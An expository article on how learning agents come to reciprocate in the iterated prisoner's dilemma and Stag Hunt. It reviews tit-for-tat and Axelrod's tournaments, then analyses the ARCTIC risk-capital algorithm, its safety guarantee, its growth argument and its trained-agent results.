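# Reciprocity in learned agents: when caution toward defection leads to lasting cooperation

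## The repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat and cautious learners

Reciprocity means cooperating with those who cooperate and holding back from those who do not. Biologists, economists and political scientists study it mostly through the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Computer scientists took up the game when they began to train agents by reward, because the players' interests only partly overlap, whereas teammates share the same interests and chess opponents have opposite ones. Since then, researchers have built or trained some agents that lower their stake after a partner defects and end up acting much like tit-for-tat, the best-known reciprocal strategy.

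### Two games

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The four possible payoffs are T (temptation) for a player who defects against a cooperator, R (reward) for each player when both cooperate, P (punishment) for each when both defect, and S (sucker) for a player who cooperates with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists also require that 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation gives each player a higher payoff than taking turns exploiting each other.

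*Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) scales the prisoner's dilemma payoffs to run from 0 to 1, which gives T = 1, R = 0.75, P = 0.25 and S = 0. It also uses the Stag Hunt, a game named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together or smaller game alone.

| Player's move | Partner's move | Player's payoff, prisoner's dilemma | Player's payoff, Stag Hunt |
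|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 0.75 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 1 | 0.75 |
| Defect | Defect | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The games differ only in that the payoffs 1 and 0.75 are swapped. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 0.25 more than cooperating whatever the partner does (1 instead of 0.75 if the partner cooperates, and 0.25 instead of 0 if the partner defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone) of a single round, though both players would earn more, 0.75 each, if they both cooperated.

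In the Stag Hunt nobody gains by betraying a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium too. But a player who doubts that their partner will cooperate may still defect. Against a partner who cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns q on average and defecting earns 0.25 + 0.5q, so cooperating is better only when q is above one half.

When the prisoner's dilemma is repeated with the same payoffs, players can base each move on what their partner did before, so defecting in one round can lower a player's payoffs in later ones. This deters defection only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they know, both defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Their moves in the second-to-last round then can't affect the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

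Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, even when the game has no known last round. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating alone. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that the theory of repeated games allows almost any outcome that gives both players at least what each could secure alone, and does not predict which one they will reach.

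### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Over ten rounds against it, a partner who always cooperates earns 7.5, one who alternates between defection and cooperation earns 5, and one who always defects earns 3.25 (1 in the first round and 0.25 in each of the other nine). So a partner who cares enough about later rounds does best by cooperating.

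Tit-for-tat also risks very little. Against a constant defector it earns 2.25 over the ten rounds, where defecting from the start would have earned 2.5. No partner can inflict a shortfall larger than this 0.25, however long the game, because tit-for-tat, once exploited, defects until the partner has cooperated. To exploit it again, the partner must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, and tit-for-tat earns 1 in that round.

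Tit-for-tat became famous through the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited people to submit computer programs for the iterated game and played them all against one another. The first tournament had 14 entries, plus a program that moved at random. Each match lasted 200 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Tit-for-tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points a match; two programs that always cooperated would each score 600. Axelrod published an analysis and called for new entries. Tit-for-tat won the second tournament too, against 62 other programs, many of them written by people who knew it had won the first.

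Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring a single partner, which it could not do because it only copied their moves. Its points came from the cooperation it drew out of others. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. Tit-for-tat is "nice" (it never defects first) and retaliatory, which discourages partners from defecting. It is also forgiving, which lets cooperation resume, and clear enough for partners to understand its strategy.

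In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015; this is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol) used the scores from the first tournament to test how well tit-for-tat would do under a different format. They split the 15 programs into three groups, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible groupings. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, while another program won 30%. When they matched only the eight "nice" programs against one another, tit-for-tat tied for last. Its original lead came largely from its scores against two of the less cooperative entries.

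The second tournament's result has held up better when rerun with its own entries. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the entries' surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the repetitions. A more elaborate variant, with added rules for breaking out of mutual retaliation and detecting partners who move at random, won most of the rest. But the field was friendly, with programs cooperating 75% of the time.

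In a field of 272 strategies, those trained by automated search took eleven of the top thirteen places, and the best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th. Tit-for-tat also dropped out of the top ten of the original field once Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, because two copies of it keep returning an accidental defection. The usual fix is generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes lets a defection go unpunished. The tournaments therefore support a fairly modest claim, that reciprocity scores well when most partners are willing to cooperate.

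### What learners do in the same game

People wrote the tournament entries by hand, whereas a learning agent acquires its policy through learning. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, define a policy as a map from the state of the game to probabilities of each action. An agent that remembers only the last round has four possible states, one for each combination of its own move and its partner's. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the two states where the partner cooperated and defects in the other two.

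In reinforcement learning, training makes an action more likely if good payoffs follow it. Q-learning, the version that most of the early work on this game used, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run payoff from taking action a in state s. After every round it corrects one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

r is the payoff just received, and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ sets how much later payoffs count. The agent usually takes the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries the other one.

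A naive learner improves its own reward and treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, even though the partner is also learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the partner cooperates with fixed probability q, cooperating earns 0.75q and defecting earns 0.25 + 0.75q, so the learner moves toward defection. The partner learns to defect for the same reason, and cooperation declines until each earns 0.25.

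An agent with memory could learn that cooperating makes its partner more likely to cooperate, but only if the partner responds that way. At the start of training, the partner's moves are close to random, so cooperating has no such effect. Both learners can settle on defection before either learns to reciprocate.

*Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Sandholm and Crites, 1996) tested Q-learners against a fixed tit-for-tat player and against other Q-learners. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but all had difficulty against another Q-learner because each was adapting to a partner whose behaviour kept changing. Longer memories and longer periods of experimenting helped, as did storing the value estimates in a table rather than a neural network.

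Later work has mostly supported the pessimistic reading. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that mutual defection remains an equilibrium when agents have memory, and show that even in the simplest repeated game, learners can be drawn to it more strongly than to the cooperative equilibria. Wolfe and Plotkin review experiments with several kinds of learner and report that they often fail to cooperate. In their own simulations, a population whose members all learn at the same rate ends up defecting unconditionally.

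Selfish learners do not always defect. Waltman and Kaymak, in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-agent Q-learning*, noted that cooperation had emerged in some Q-learning experiments but not in others, and proved that it can emerge under certain assumptions. According to Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the outcome for a wide class of such algorithms depends on how the learning rate relates to the payoffs.

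*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) gives the clearest account of how learners might escape mutual defection. Two copies of one learner share a single table of value estimates and start out defecting, with estimates that are too optimistic. Each round of mutual defection lowers the estimate for defecting until the untested estimate for cooperating is higher, and both copies switch in the same round. After further corrections to the estimates, they arrive at win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. The proof covers only copies, which automatically switch together. A learner that switched alone against a defector would earn 0 in that round.

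Bertrand and colleagues' learners cannot settle on tit-for-tat, for a reason relevant to every attempt to get reciprocity from self-interest. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. If the other retaliates, it earns 1, then 0, then 1 again, an average of 0.5. If it lets the defection pass, it earns 0.75 in every round. A learner that looks a few rounds ahead therefore has no reason to retaliate against a partner who already reciprocates, and its best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate. Retaliation increases the learner's payoff only against partners who would otherwise keep defecting.

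### Caution and the safe value

If reward does not reliably teach agents to retaliate, caution might do the work instead. The word covers several things, however.

A cautious agent may limit its worst-case loss by choosing moves as if its partner were as hostile as possible, even if it never meets such a partner. It may respond to its actual partner, withdrawing cooperation after that partner defects. It may also accept a lower average reward in return for steadier rewards.

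These kinds of caution can lead to different behavior. An agent that always defects limits its worst-case loss as far as any agent can, but it has no cooperation to withdraw. Tit-for-tat withdraws cooperation as soon as its partner defects, but it can lose 0.25 by cooperating in the first round. The effect of disliking variable rewards depends on the game. Suppose an agent plays a single round against a partner who cooperates half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating yields 0 or 0.75 and defecting yields 0.25 or 1. The spread is the same, so a dislike of variability gives no reason to prefer either action. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating yields 0 or 1 and defecting yields 0.25 or 0.75. Both average 0.5, but defecting has the smaller spread, so an agent that dislikes variability would defect.

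Of these, worst-case loss has the most exact measure. The safe value of a game (theorists call it the minimax value) is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the partner does:

$$v = \max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\tau}\; E[u(\sigma,\tau)]$$

where σ is the player's strategy, τ the partner's, and u the player's payoff. Suppose the player cooperates with probability p. A partner who defects holds the player to 0.25(1 − p) in either game. A partner who cooperates gives the player 1 − 0.25p in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.75 + 0.25p in the Stag Hunt, which is always more, so the defector is the worst case in both. The guarantee 0.25(1 − p) is largest at p = 0. The safe value is therefore 0.25 in both games, and only constant defection secures it. Roman and colleagues call a strategy safe if its expected payoff never falls below this value, whoever the partner is. Tit-for-tat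 narrowly fails the test: over 100 rounds against a constant defector it collects 24.75, where the safe total is 25.

An agent that insists on full safety defects in every round, and two such agents earn 0.25 each for as long as they play, even in the Stag Hunt, where neither could gain by betraying the other. The other kinds of caution don't change this, because permanent defection already satisfies them. It never rewards a defector with cooperation, and it gives two such agents a constant payoff. Tit-for-tat avoids this outcome because it cooperates before it has any evidence about its partner, and cooperates again once the partner has done so. Neither habit is a form of caution, so a cautious learner needs something more to make it offer cooperation and keep offering it when some offers go unreturned.

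## A learner that risks only what it has already won

Roman and colleagues built an agent, ARCTIC, that risks only its earlier winnings when it cooperates. ARCTIC starts by assuming the worst about its partner, so it defects, and it tracks how far its payoffs have exceeded the safe value of 0.25 a round. This surplus is its risk capital, an investor's term for money one is willing to lose. When the partner cooperates, the capital grows and ARCTIC begins to cooperate too. When the partner defects against a cooperating ARCTIC, the capital shrinks, and once it runs out ARCTIC goes back to defecting. The resulting play often looks a lot like tit-for-tat, although the algorithm contains no instruction to copy the partner.

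### Gifts from a careless opponent

The accounting comes from research on poker. Two-player poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. An equilibrium strategy in such a game secures the safe value against anyone, but a program can win more from a weak opponent by studying the opponent's mistakes and choosing the best response to them. To do so, the program has to leave the equilibrium, and an opponent who was only pretending to be weak can then exploit it.

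Epsilon-safety measures how exposed a strategy is. A strategy σ is ε-safe if its expected payoff never falls more than ε below the safe value v, whatever strategy τ the other player uses:

$$E[u(\sigma,\tau)] \;\ge\; v-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with probability p lowers the guaranteed payoff by 0.25p, so it is ε-safe only if p is at most 4ε. Cooperating with certainty requires an ε of at least 0.25.

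*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) traces the concept to McCracken and Bowling, whose algorithm adjusted ε during play but guaranteed the safe value only in an infinitely long game. Ganzfried and Sandholm solved the problem for games of finite length in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), after first conjecturing that it had no solution. Their method relies on what they call gifts. An opponent gives a gift by playing a strategy that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy. A player using that equilibrium strategy then earns more than the safe value. In Kuhn poker, a simplified three-card game, a player who calls a bet with the lowest card is certain to lose, so the call is a gift. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, since playing each move a third of the time earns the same against every opponent.

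The algorithm Risk What You've Won in Expectation keeps a budget k that starts at zero. In each round it picks the k-safe strategy that does best against its current model of the opponent. It then adds to k the amount by which its expected payoff exceeded the safe value, or subtracts the shortfall. The update uses expected payoffs so that a lucky card does not count as a gift. When the algorithm cannot observe everything the opponent would have done, it assumes the least favorable behavior consistent with the observed moves.

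Jeary and Turrini tested an adapted version on six-card Kuhn poker, in 40,000 runs of 1,000 hands each. The first player in this game should expect to lose 0.061 a hand. Against an opponent who moved at random, the adapted algorithm won 0.270 a hand, while the equilibrium strategy won 0.141. In a harder test, the opponent moved at random for 100 hands and then switched to the most damaging strategy available for the other 900. The algorithm still lost only 0.035 a hand, slightly less than the equilibrium strategy's 0.041, because it had risked only what the opponent had already given away.

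In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner's cooperation has the same effect as a gift in poker, since it raises a defecting player's payoff from 0.25 to 1. If Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithm played this game unchanged, it would accumulate these gains but never risk them on cooperation, because defecting is the best response to any fixed prediction of the partner's next move. An agent will risk its gains on cooperation only if it expects that cooperating now will change what the partner does later.

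### Two beliefs about the partner

Roman and colleagues supply this expectation with what they call a policy-conditioned belief, a function that takes the agent's own strategy and returns the partner's. Both players move at the same time, so the agent's choice can't affect the partner's move in that round. The function is a mathematical convenience for describing hostile and cooperative partners in the same terms.

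The first belief treats the partner as an adversary who always picks whatever hurts the agent most:

$$p^{A}(\sigma)=\arg\min_{\tau} E[u(\sigma,\tau)]$$

In both games this means a partner who always defects, so an agent with only this belief would defect in every round.

The second belief treats the partner as someone who rewards cooperation. Let α be the probability that the agent cooperates in the coming round, and x a threshold between 0 and 1. The partner cooperates with probability β in this round whatever the agent does. In all later rounds it cooperates with probability β⁺ if the agent met the threshold, and with a lower probability β⁻ if not:

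$$p^{C}(\alpha)=\begin{cases}(\beta,\beta^{+}) & \text{if } \alpha\ge x\\ (\beta,\beta^{-}) & \text{if } \alpha<x\end{cases}$$

This belief resembles expecting the partner to play tit-for-tat, but it is more optimistic in two ways. Under this belief, the partner sees the probabilities behind the agent's moves, not just the moves themselves. A single decision also settles the partner's behavior for the rest of the game, whereas a tit-for-tat player responds to each move for only one round.

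ARCTIC mixes the two beliefs, giving weight ε to the cooperative one and 1 − ε to the adversarial one, where ε is the agent's risk capital. An agent with no capital plans as if it were facing an adversary, and an agent with capital of 1 plans as if cooperation were sure to be rewarded. In between, the agent plans as if there were a probability ε that its partner is the kind that rewards cooperation.

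### The algorithm

ARCTIC needs to know the safe value v before play begins. The designer also chooses x and β, sets β⁺ to 1 and β⁻ to 0, and usually starts the capital ε at 0. In every round the agent then does the following:

1. It forms the mixed belief (1 − ε)pᴬ + εpᶜ.
2. It finds the strategy with the highest expected payoff under that belief.
3. It plays a move from this strategy while the partner plays its own.
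4. It adds to ε the difference between its expected payoff against the partner's strategy and the safe value, and cuts ε back to 1 if the result is larger.

The fourth step gives the agent its memory. ARCTIC stores a single number that summarizes how well the partner has treated it so far, not a record of each player's actions.

The second step determines when it cooperates. Cooperating costs something in the current round and, if the partner is the rewarding kind, pays something back in later ones. Roman and colleagues show that cooperating is the better choice when

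$$\alpha(P-S)-\varepsilon\alpha\beta(R+P-S-T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{n-1}\gamma^{t}\varepsilon(\beta^{+}-\beta^{-})\bigl[\bar\alpha(R+P-S-T)+T-P\bigr]$$

where n is the number of rounds, γ the discount factor, and ᾱ the probability that the agent cooperates in later rounds. The left side is the immediate cost and the right side the expected later gain.

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used here, R + P − S − T is 0.75 + 0.25 − 0 − 1, which is zero, so most of the formula disappears. Take x = 1, so that only full cooperation counts, a discount factor of 0.9 and a long game. The later rounds then have a combined weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. The condition becomes

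$$0.25\;\le\;\varepsilon\times 0.75\times 9=6.75\,\varepsilon$$

and ε has to be at least 1/27, or about 0.037. In other words, cooperating costs 0.25 now, while a rewarding partner would return 0.75 in every later round, worth 6.75 today. At those odds a chance of one in 27 is enough.

The threshold is this low because the agent believes that a single act of cooperation earns a reward that never ends. If it expected the partner to return its cooperation for only one round, as tit-for-tat does, the gain would be 0.9 × 0.75 and the agent would need capital of 0.37. In the Stag Hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator pays more than defecting, the long-game threshold is slightly lower, about 0.028.

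The choice of x also affects how often ARCTIC cooperates. Each cooperative move in this prisoner's dilemma lowers the agent's payoff by 0.25 whatever the partner does, so ARCTIC cooperates no more than the belief requires. With x = 0.5, it would cooperate half the time.

### Playing tit-for-tat, a defector and a copy of itself

Suppose that ARCTIC, with x = 1 and no capital, meets tit-for-tat.

| Round | Capital before | ARCTIC | Tit-for-tat | ARCTIC's payoff | Capital after |
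|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Defects | Cooperates | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 0.75 | 1 |

ARCTIC defects in the first round because it has no winnings to risk. Tit-for-tat cooperates, so ARCTIC earns 0.75 above the safe value. This gain is more than enough to make cooperation worthwhile, so ARCTIC cooperates in round 2, while tit-for-tat defects to punish the earlier defection. ARCTIC loses 0.25, which is less than it had gained, so it cooperates again. Both players cooperate from round 3 onward. Over ten rounds each earns 7, compared with 7.5 if both had cooperated from the start.

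ARCTIC never cooperates with a constant defector, because both earn 0.25 in every round and the capital stays at zero.

With an established partner, ARCTIC is much more patient than tit-for-tat. Starting with capital of 1, it tolerates four defections in a row, as its capital falls to 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and then 0, before it defects in return. If the partner then cooperates once, ARCTIC gains 0.75 of capital and resumes cooperating. It therefore handles accidental defections better than tit-for-tat. If one of two ARCTIC players with full capital defects by mistake, the other loses 0.25 of capital and continues to cooperate. However, a calculating partner can exploit this patience by defecting occasionally for profit.

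Two exact copies that both start with no capital never cooperate. Each defects and earns exactly the safe value, so neither has any surplus to risk in the next round. The rule can sustain cooperation and restore it after a lapse, but two equally cautious players need something from outside to start it.

A single mistake is enough to start lasting cooperation between two copies of the learner. If the first copy cooperates by accident and the update counts the moves actually made, the first copy's capital drops to −0.25 and the second's rises to 0.75. In the next round the second copy cooperates while the first defects, which brings both to 0.5, and they cooperate from then on. The same happens if the designer gives even one copy a starting capital above 0.037. That copy cooperates in the first round while the other defects, which gives the other enough capital to cooperate in the next round.

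Roman and colleagues ran simulations of this kind in which 5% of moves were random, and averaged the results over 200 runs of 100 rounds each. In the prisoner's dilemma, ARCTIC soon cooperated at rate x with tit-for-tat and with an agent that held only the cooperative belief. Capital built up more slowly when it played a copy of itself, and its cooperation with a defector stayed very low. In the Stag Hunt, ARCTIC learned to cooperate fully with every partner except the defector if x and β were large enough.

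### What the capital covers

Roman and colleagues state that ARCTIC is safe based on Ganzfried and Sandholm's results, but ARCTIC leaves out the restriction that made the original algorithm safe. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes those results as a guarantee for repeated two-player zero-sum games. The prisoner's dilemma is not zero-sum, but that alone does not invalidate the guarantee, because a worst-case guarantee depends only on the agent's own payoffs.

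Risk What You've Won in Expectation may only use strategies whose worst-case loss fits within its budget. Jeary and Turrini's proof for their adapted version depends on the same restriction, which keeps the budget from going below zero. ARCTIC has no such restriction. It cooperates whenever its capital is above 0.037, although one unreturned cooperation loses the agent 0.25. If an agent starts with capital of 0.04 and meets a constant defector, its first-round loss is more than six times the most it was meant to risk.

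Roman and colleagues assume that payoffs range from 0 to 1 when they prove that a belief close to the adversarial one is ε-safe. They add in a footnote that the agent is only Kε-safe if payoffs span a range of K. Single-round payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma lie between 0 and 1, but ARCTIC decides whether to cooperate by adding up discounted payoffs over the whole remaining game. With a discount factor of 0.9, that total can range from 0 to 10. K is therefore 10, and an agent with capital of 0.037 could lose up to ten times that amount, or 0.37, without violating the guarantee. A loss of 0.25 is within this limit.

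In practice the damage is small. If ARCTIC starts at zero and both players make definite moves, its capital changes only in steps of 0.25, apart from the cap at 1. It therefore has either no capital or enough to cover a full loss, so the exact algorithm is safe. When players randomize, however, ARCTIC can risk more than it has won. A partner who cooperates with 5% probability in the first round raises ARCTIC's expected payoff by 0.0375, which is just above the threshold. ARCTIC then cooperates for certain, and if the partner defects, ARCTIC's expected total falls about 0.21 below the safe level. Its capital is then negative, and it defects until the partner has made up the loss. An agent that starts at zero and follows the rule without errors can never fall further below the safe level than this, however long the game.

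The mismatch arises because ε is used both as a probability and as a limit on the agent's losses. If the probability that the partner will reward cooperation is 0.037, the agent has good reason to cooperate, given how much a rewarding partner would return. But 0.037 is also the most the agent can lose, and cooperating risks losing more than that. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, which deals with games that are not zero-sum, Damer and Gini use one number for the agent's confidence in a prediction of the other player's behavior and another for the risk it will tolerate.

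Rescaling would also work. For games with a wider range of payoffs, Roman and colleagues divide each gain or loss by K before adding it to the capital. With K = 10 here, an unreturned cooperation would reduce the capital by 0.025, which a capital of 0.037 can cover. Play against tit-for-tat would still match the table, since the first-round gain would be 0.075 and the capital would stay above the threshold.

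More recent work on safe exploitation checks each strategy's worst case before using it. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026), an agent in a zero-sum game may only use plans that stay within a fixed loss of what its starting strategy guarantees, including plans meant to learn about the opponent. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), the agent proposes strategies based on how often the opponent has made each move, then calculates how much each strategy could lose against the best possible reply before deciding whether to play it.

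In zero-sum games, standard learning algorithms can win an amount proportional to the number of rounds T if the opponent plays badly, but they may lose an amount that grows with the square root of T. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) finds that in fair zero-sum games, a player can keep the same potential winnings while limiting the possible loss to a constant. Roman and colleagues similarly claim that a small fixed stake can grow into nearly full cooperation.

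### How fast a small stake grows

The argument concerns a stricter agent than the one in the algorithm. This agent's probability of cooperating in any round is at most its capital divided by P − S, the payoff it loses by cooperating when the partner defects, so its expected loss in a round never exceeds its capital. The partner starts by defecting and then rewards whatever cooperation it has received. The agent's expected payoff in a round is the safe value plus d times its probability of cooperating in the previous round, where d measures how generously the partner responds.

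Each round's returns enlarge the capital, which permits more cooperation, which brings larger returns. If α̃ₖ is the highest probability of cooperation permitted in round k, then

$$\tilde\alpha_k \;\le\; \tilde\alpha_{k-1}+C\,\tilde\alpha_{k-2},\qquad C=\frac{d}{P-S}$$

When C is 1 this is the rule behind the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and the permitted cooperation grows by a factor that approaches the golden ratio, about 1.62. In general the growth factor is

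$$\Phi_C=\frac{1+\sqrt{1+4C}}{2}$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation yields 0.5 more than the safe value, so d can be set to 0.5. Then C is 0.5/0.25 = 2 and the growth factor is also 2. In the proof, the first permitted level of cooperation equals the stake, so an agent with a stake of 0.01 can cooperate at 0.01, then 0.02, 0.04 and so on. The limit passes 1 after seven doublings, and from then on the agent can cooperate fully. Compared with an agent that cooperated from the start, it loses about 4 points by the formula, all in those first rounds. That is about 5% of the 75 points available over 100 rounds, and about 0.5% of the 750 available over 1,000.

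The calculation leaves out what it costs the agent to cooperate before the partner has caught up. If the partner cooperates as often as the agent did one round earlier, the agent's true expected payoff is

$$0.25+0.75\,\alpha_{t-1}-0.25\,\alpha_t$$

This equals 0.25 + 0.5αₜ₋₁, the figure assumed in the proof, only when the agent cooperates no more than it did in the previous round. While its cooperation is doubling, its surplus is only half the assumed amount.

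Counting what the agent loses by cooperating slows the growth of its capital but doesn't stop it. An agent that starts with a capital of 0.01 can cooperate with a probability of 4% in the first round, which uses up all its capital. In the second round it has nothing left and defects, while its partner cooperates with the same 4% probability, which raises the agent's capital to 0.03. This allows a 12% chance of cooperating in the third round, then 36% in the fifth and full cooperation in the seventh. The capital triples every two rounds, so it grows by a factor of about 1.73 per round instead of 2.

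A less realistic assumption is that the partner can respond to a probability. When the agent defects, a partner who sees only moves can't tell that it had a 4% chance of cooperating. Suppose the partner defects until it has seen the agent cooperate once. Until then, it looks exactly like a constant defector. If the agent may lose no more than 0.01 in expectation to a constant defector, and each cooperative move loses 0.25, it can make at most 0.04 such moves on average. It therefore has at most a 4% chance of ever cooperating, even in an endless game. In at least 96% of games, cooperation never begins and the agent has no winnings to reinvest.

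So against a partner of this kind, compounding can't replace going first. One player has to cooperate without evidence that the other will respond. A player that cooperates with certainty can lose up to 0.25, the same amount that tit-for-tat risks in its first round. Tit-for-tat takes that risk when it plays against ARCTIC.

### The trained agents

The simulations computed ARCTIC's best move directly. Roman and colleagues also trained neural networks to follow the same principle, using A3C, a reinforcement learning method in which several copies of an agent gather experience in parallel. They taught an agent a belief by making it true during training. Once the agent had cooperated enough, they added its reward to its partner's, which gave the partner a reason to help it. They then put the trained agent in the ordinary game, where the partner received only its own payoffs. ARCTIC's network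 took the agent's current capital as input and had some memory of earlier rounds.

The networks used x = 0.5. For each kind of agent, Roman and colleagues trained three versions from different random starting points and averaged the scores over 300 games of 100 rounds. The table gives ARCTIC's own score. The baseline is an ordinary A3C agent, and the trusting agent learned with the cooperative belief alone.

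| ARCTIC's partner | Prisoner's dilemma, starting capital 0 | Prisoner's dilemma, starting capital 1 | Stag Hunt, starting capital 0 | Stag Hunt, starting capital 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ARCTIC agent | 34.12 | 45.35 | 27.02 | 73.36 |
| Baseline | 24.83 | 24.65 | 94.31 | 95.19 |
| Trusting agent | 57.84 | 56.23 | 93.52 | 94.56 |
| Defector | 24.82 | 24.64 | 24.85 | 24.60 |

The protection against defectors worked. Constant defection would have earned 25 against them, and ARCTIC never fell more than 0.4 short of this, even with a starting capital of 1. With the same starting capital, the exact algorithm with x = 1 would have cooperated four times before stopping, and so lost a full point.

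Cooperation between two ARCTIC agents was much weaker. In the prisoner's dilemma, 100 rounds of mutual defection earn each player 25, and 100 rounds of mutual cooperation earn each 75. With no starting capital, ARCTIC agents earned 34.12, which is 18% of the way from 25 to 75. With a starting capital of 1, they got 41% of the way. Part of the shortfall comes from the choice of x, since two agents that each cooperate half the time earn only 50. The agents with starting capital came fairly close to 50, but those without it still missed most of the gain from 25 to 50.

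On this payoff scale, each cooperative move lowers the mover's score by 0.25 and raises the partner's by 0.75, whatever the partner does, so a pair of scores is enough to work out how often each agent cooperated. The trusting agent cooperated in about 60% of rounds against every partner, including the defector, who scored 70.34 to its 9.89. It had learned to cooperate at a roughly fixed rate and didn't reciprocate. ARCTIC cooperated with the trusting agent about half the time and scored 57.84, while the baseline defected against it and scored 70.29. ARCTIC's match with the trusting agent shows that ARCTIC responds to cooperation. Among the trained agents, only ARCTIC's games against itself show that its cooperation also drew cooperation from its partner.

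In the Stag Hunt, two baseline agents scored 99.53 each, almost the full 100. Two ARCTIC agents with no starting capital scored 27.02, achieving about 3% of the possible gain over mutual defection, even though their threshold for cooperating should have been lower than in the prisoner's dilemma. A starting capital of 1 raised that share to 64%. Roman and colleagues don't explain why self-play did so much worse in the easier game. Chance may account for some of the difference, since they used three training runs and reported no spread.

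They argue that developers would choose agents like ARCTIC out of self-interest, because such agents cooperate without leaving themselves open to attack. The Stag Hunt scores support this only while few others choose ARCTIC, and the case for the baseline agent grows stronger as more do. Against a defector, the baseline scored 0.13 and ARCTIC 24.85, while against a baseline partner ARCTIC scored only about 5 points less than the baseline did. If these were the only two kinds of partner, a developer would do better with ARCTIC when more than about 17% of them were defectors. But against an ARCTIC partner, the baseline scored 78.61 and a second ARCTIC agent 27.02. The baseline still did better with the larger starting capital, by 81.92 to 73.36.

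The results from the prisoner's dilemma support the paper's argument better. There, ARCTIC lost about 0.2 points compared with the baseline when it met a baseline agent or a defector, and gained about 9 when it met another ARCTIC agent. Adopting ARCTIC therefore risks little and brings a much larger gain if others adopt it too.

Both games also give the agent information it would lack in most settings. ARCTIC must be given the safe value in advance, and it needs a clear distinction between cooperating and defecting, which a game with two labeled moves provides. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that in larger environments an agent would have to estimate these things or do without them. The capital also does not guarantee ARCTIC a fair share of the gains, since a partner who keeps its average payoff just above 0.25 never exhausts the capital.

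## What a partner gains by exploiting a cautious learner

ARCTIC's risk capital limits how much it can lose to a partner. Whether the partner cooperates depends on which strategy gives the partner the highest reward, and a learner that limits its losses can still give its partner good reason to defect. Tit-for-tat is a useful comparison because the best reply to it can be calculated exactly.

### The best reply to tit-for-tat

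In the long run, a partner who always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 0.75 a round, more than it would by alternating between defection and cooperation or by always defecting. But a partner who cares mostly about the current round may still prefer the immediate payoff of 1 from defecting.

Cooperating instead of defecting costs the partner 0.25 now, whatever tit-for-tat does in the same round. It also makes tit-for-tat cooperate in the next round instead of defecting, which is worth 0.75 to the partner, whatever the partner does then. If a payoff in the next round counts for γ times as much as one now, cooperating pays when

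$$0.75\,\gamma \ge 0.25,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma\ge\tfrac13$$

The same calculation applies in every round. If the discount factor γ is above 1/3, no plan beats steady cooperation, and if it is below 1/3, the partner does best to defect throughout. This factor can also represent the probability that the game continues for another round. At γ = 1/3, a game lasts 1.5 rounds on average, so tit-for-tat can deter defection even in short relationships.

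For other payoffs the condition is

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\max\left\{\frac{T-R}{T-P},\;\frac{T-R}{R-S}\right\}$$

where the first fraction rules out permanent defection and the second rules out alternation. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so his tournament payoffs call for a considerably more patient partner.

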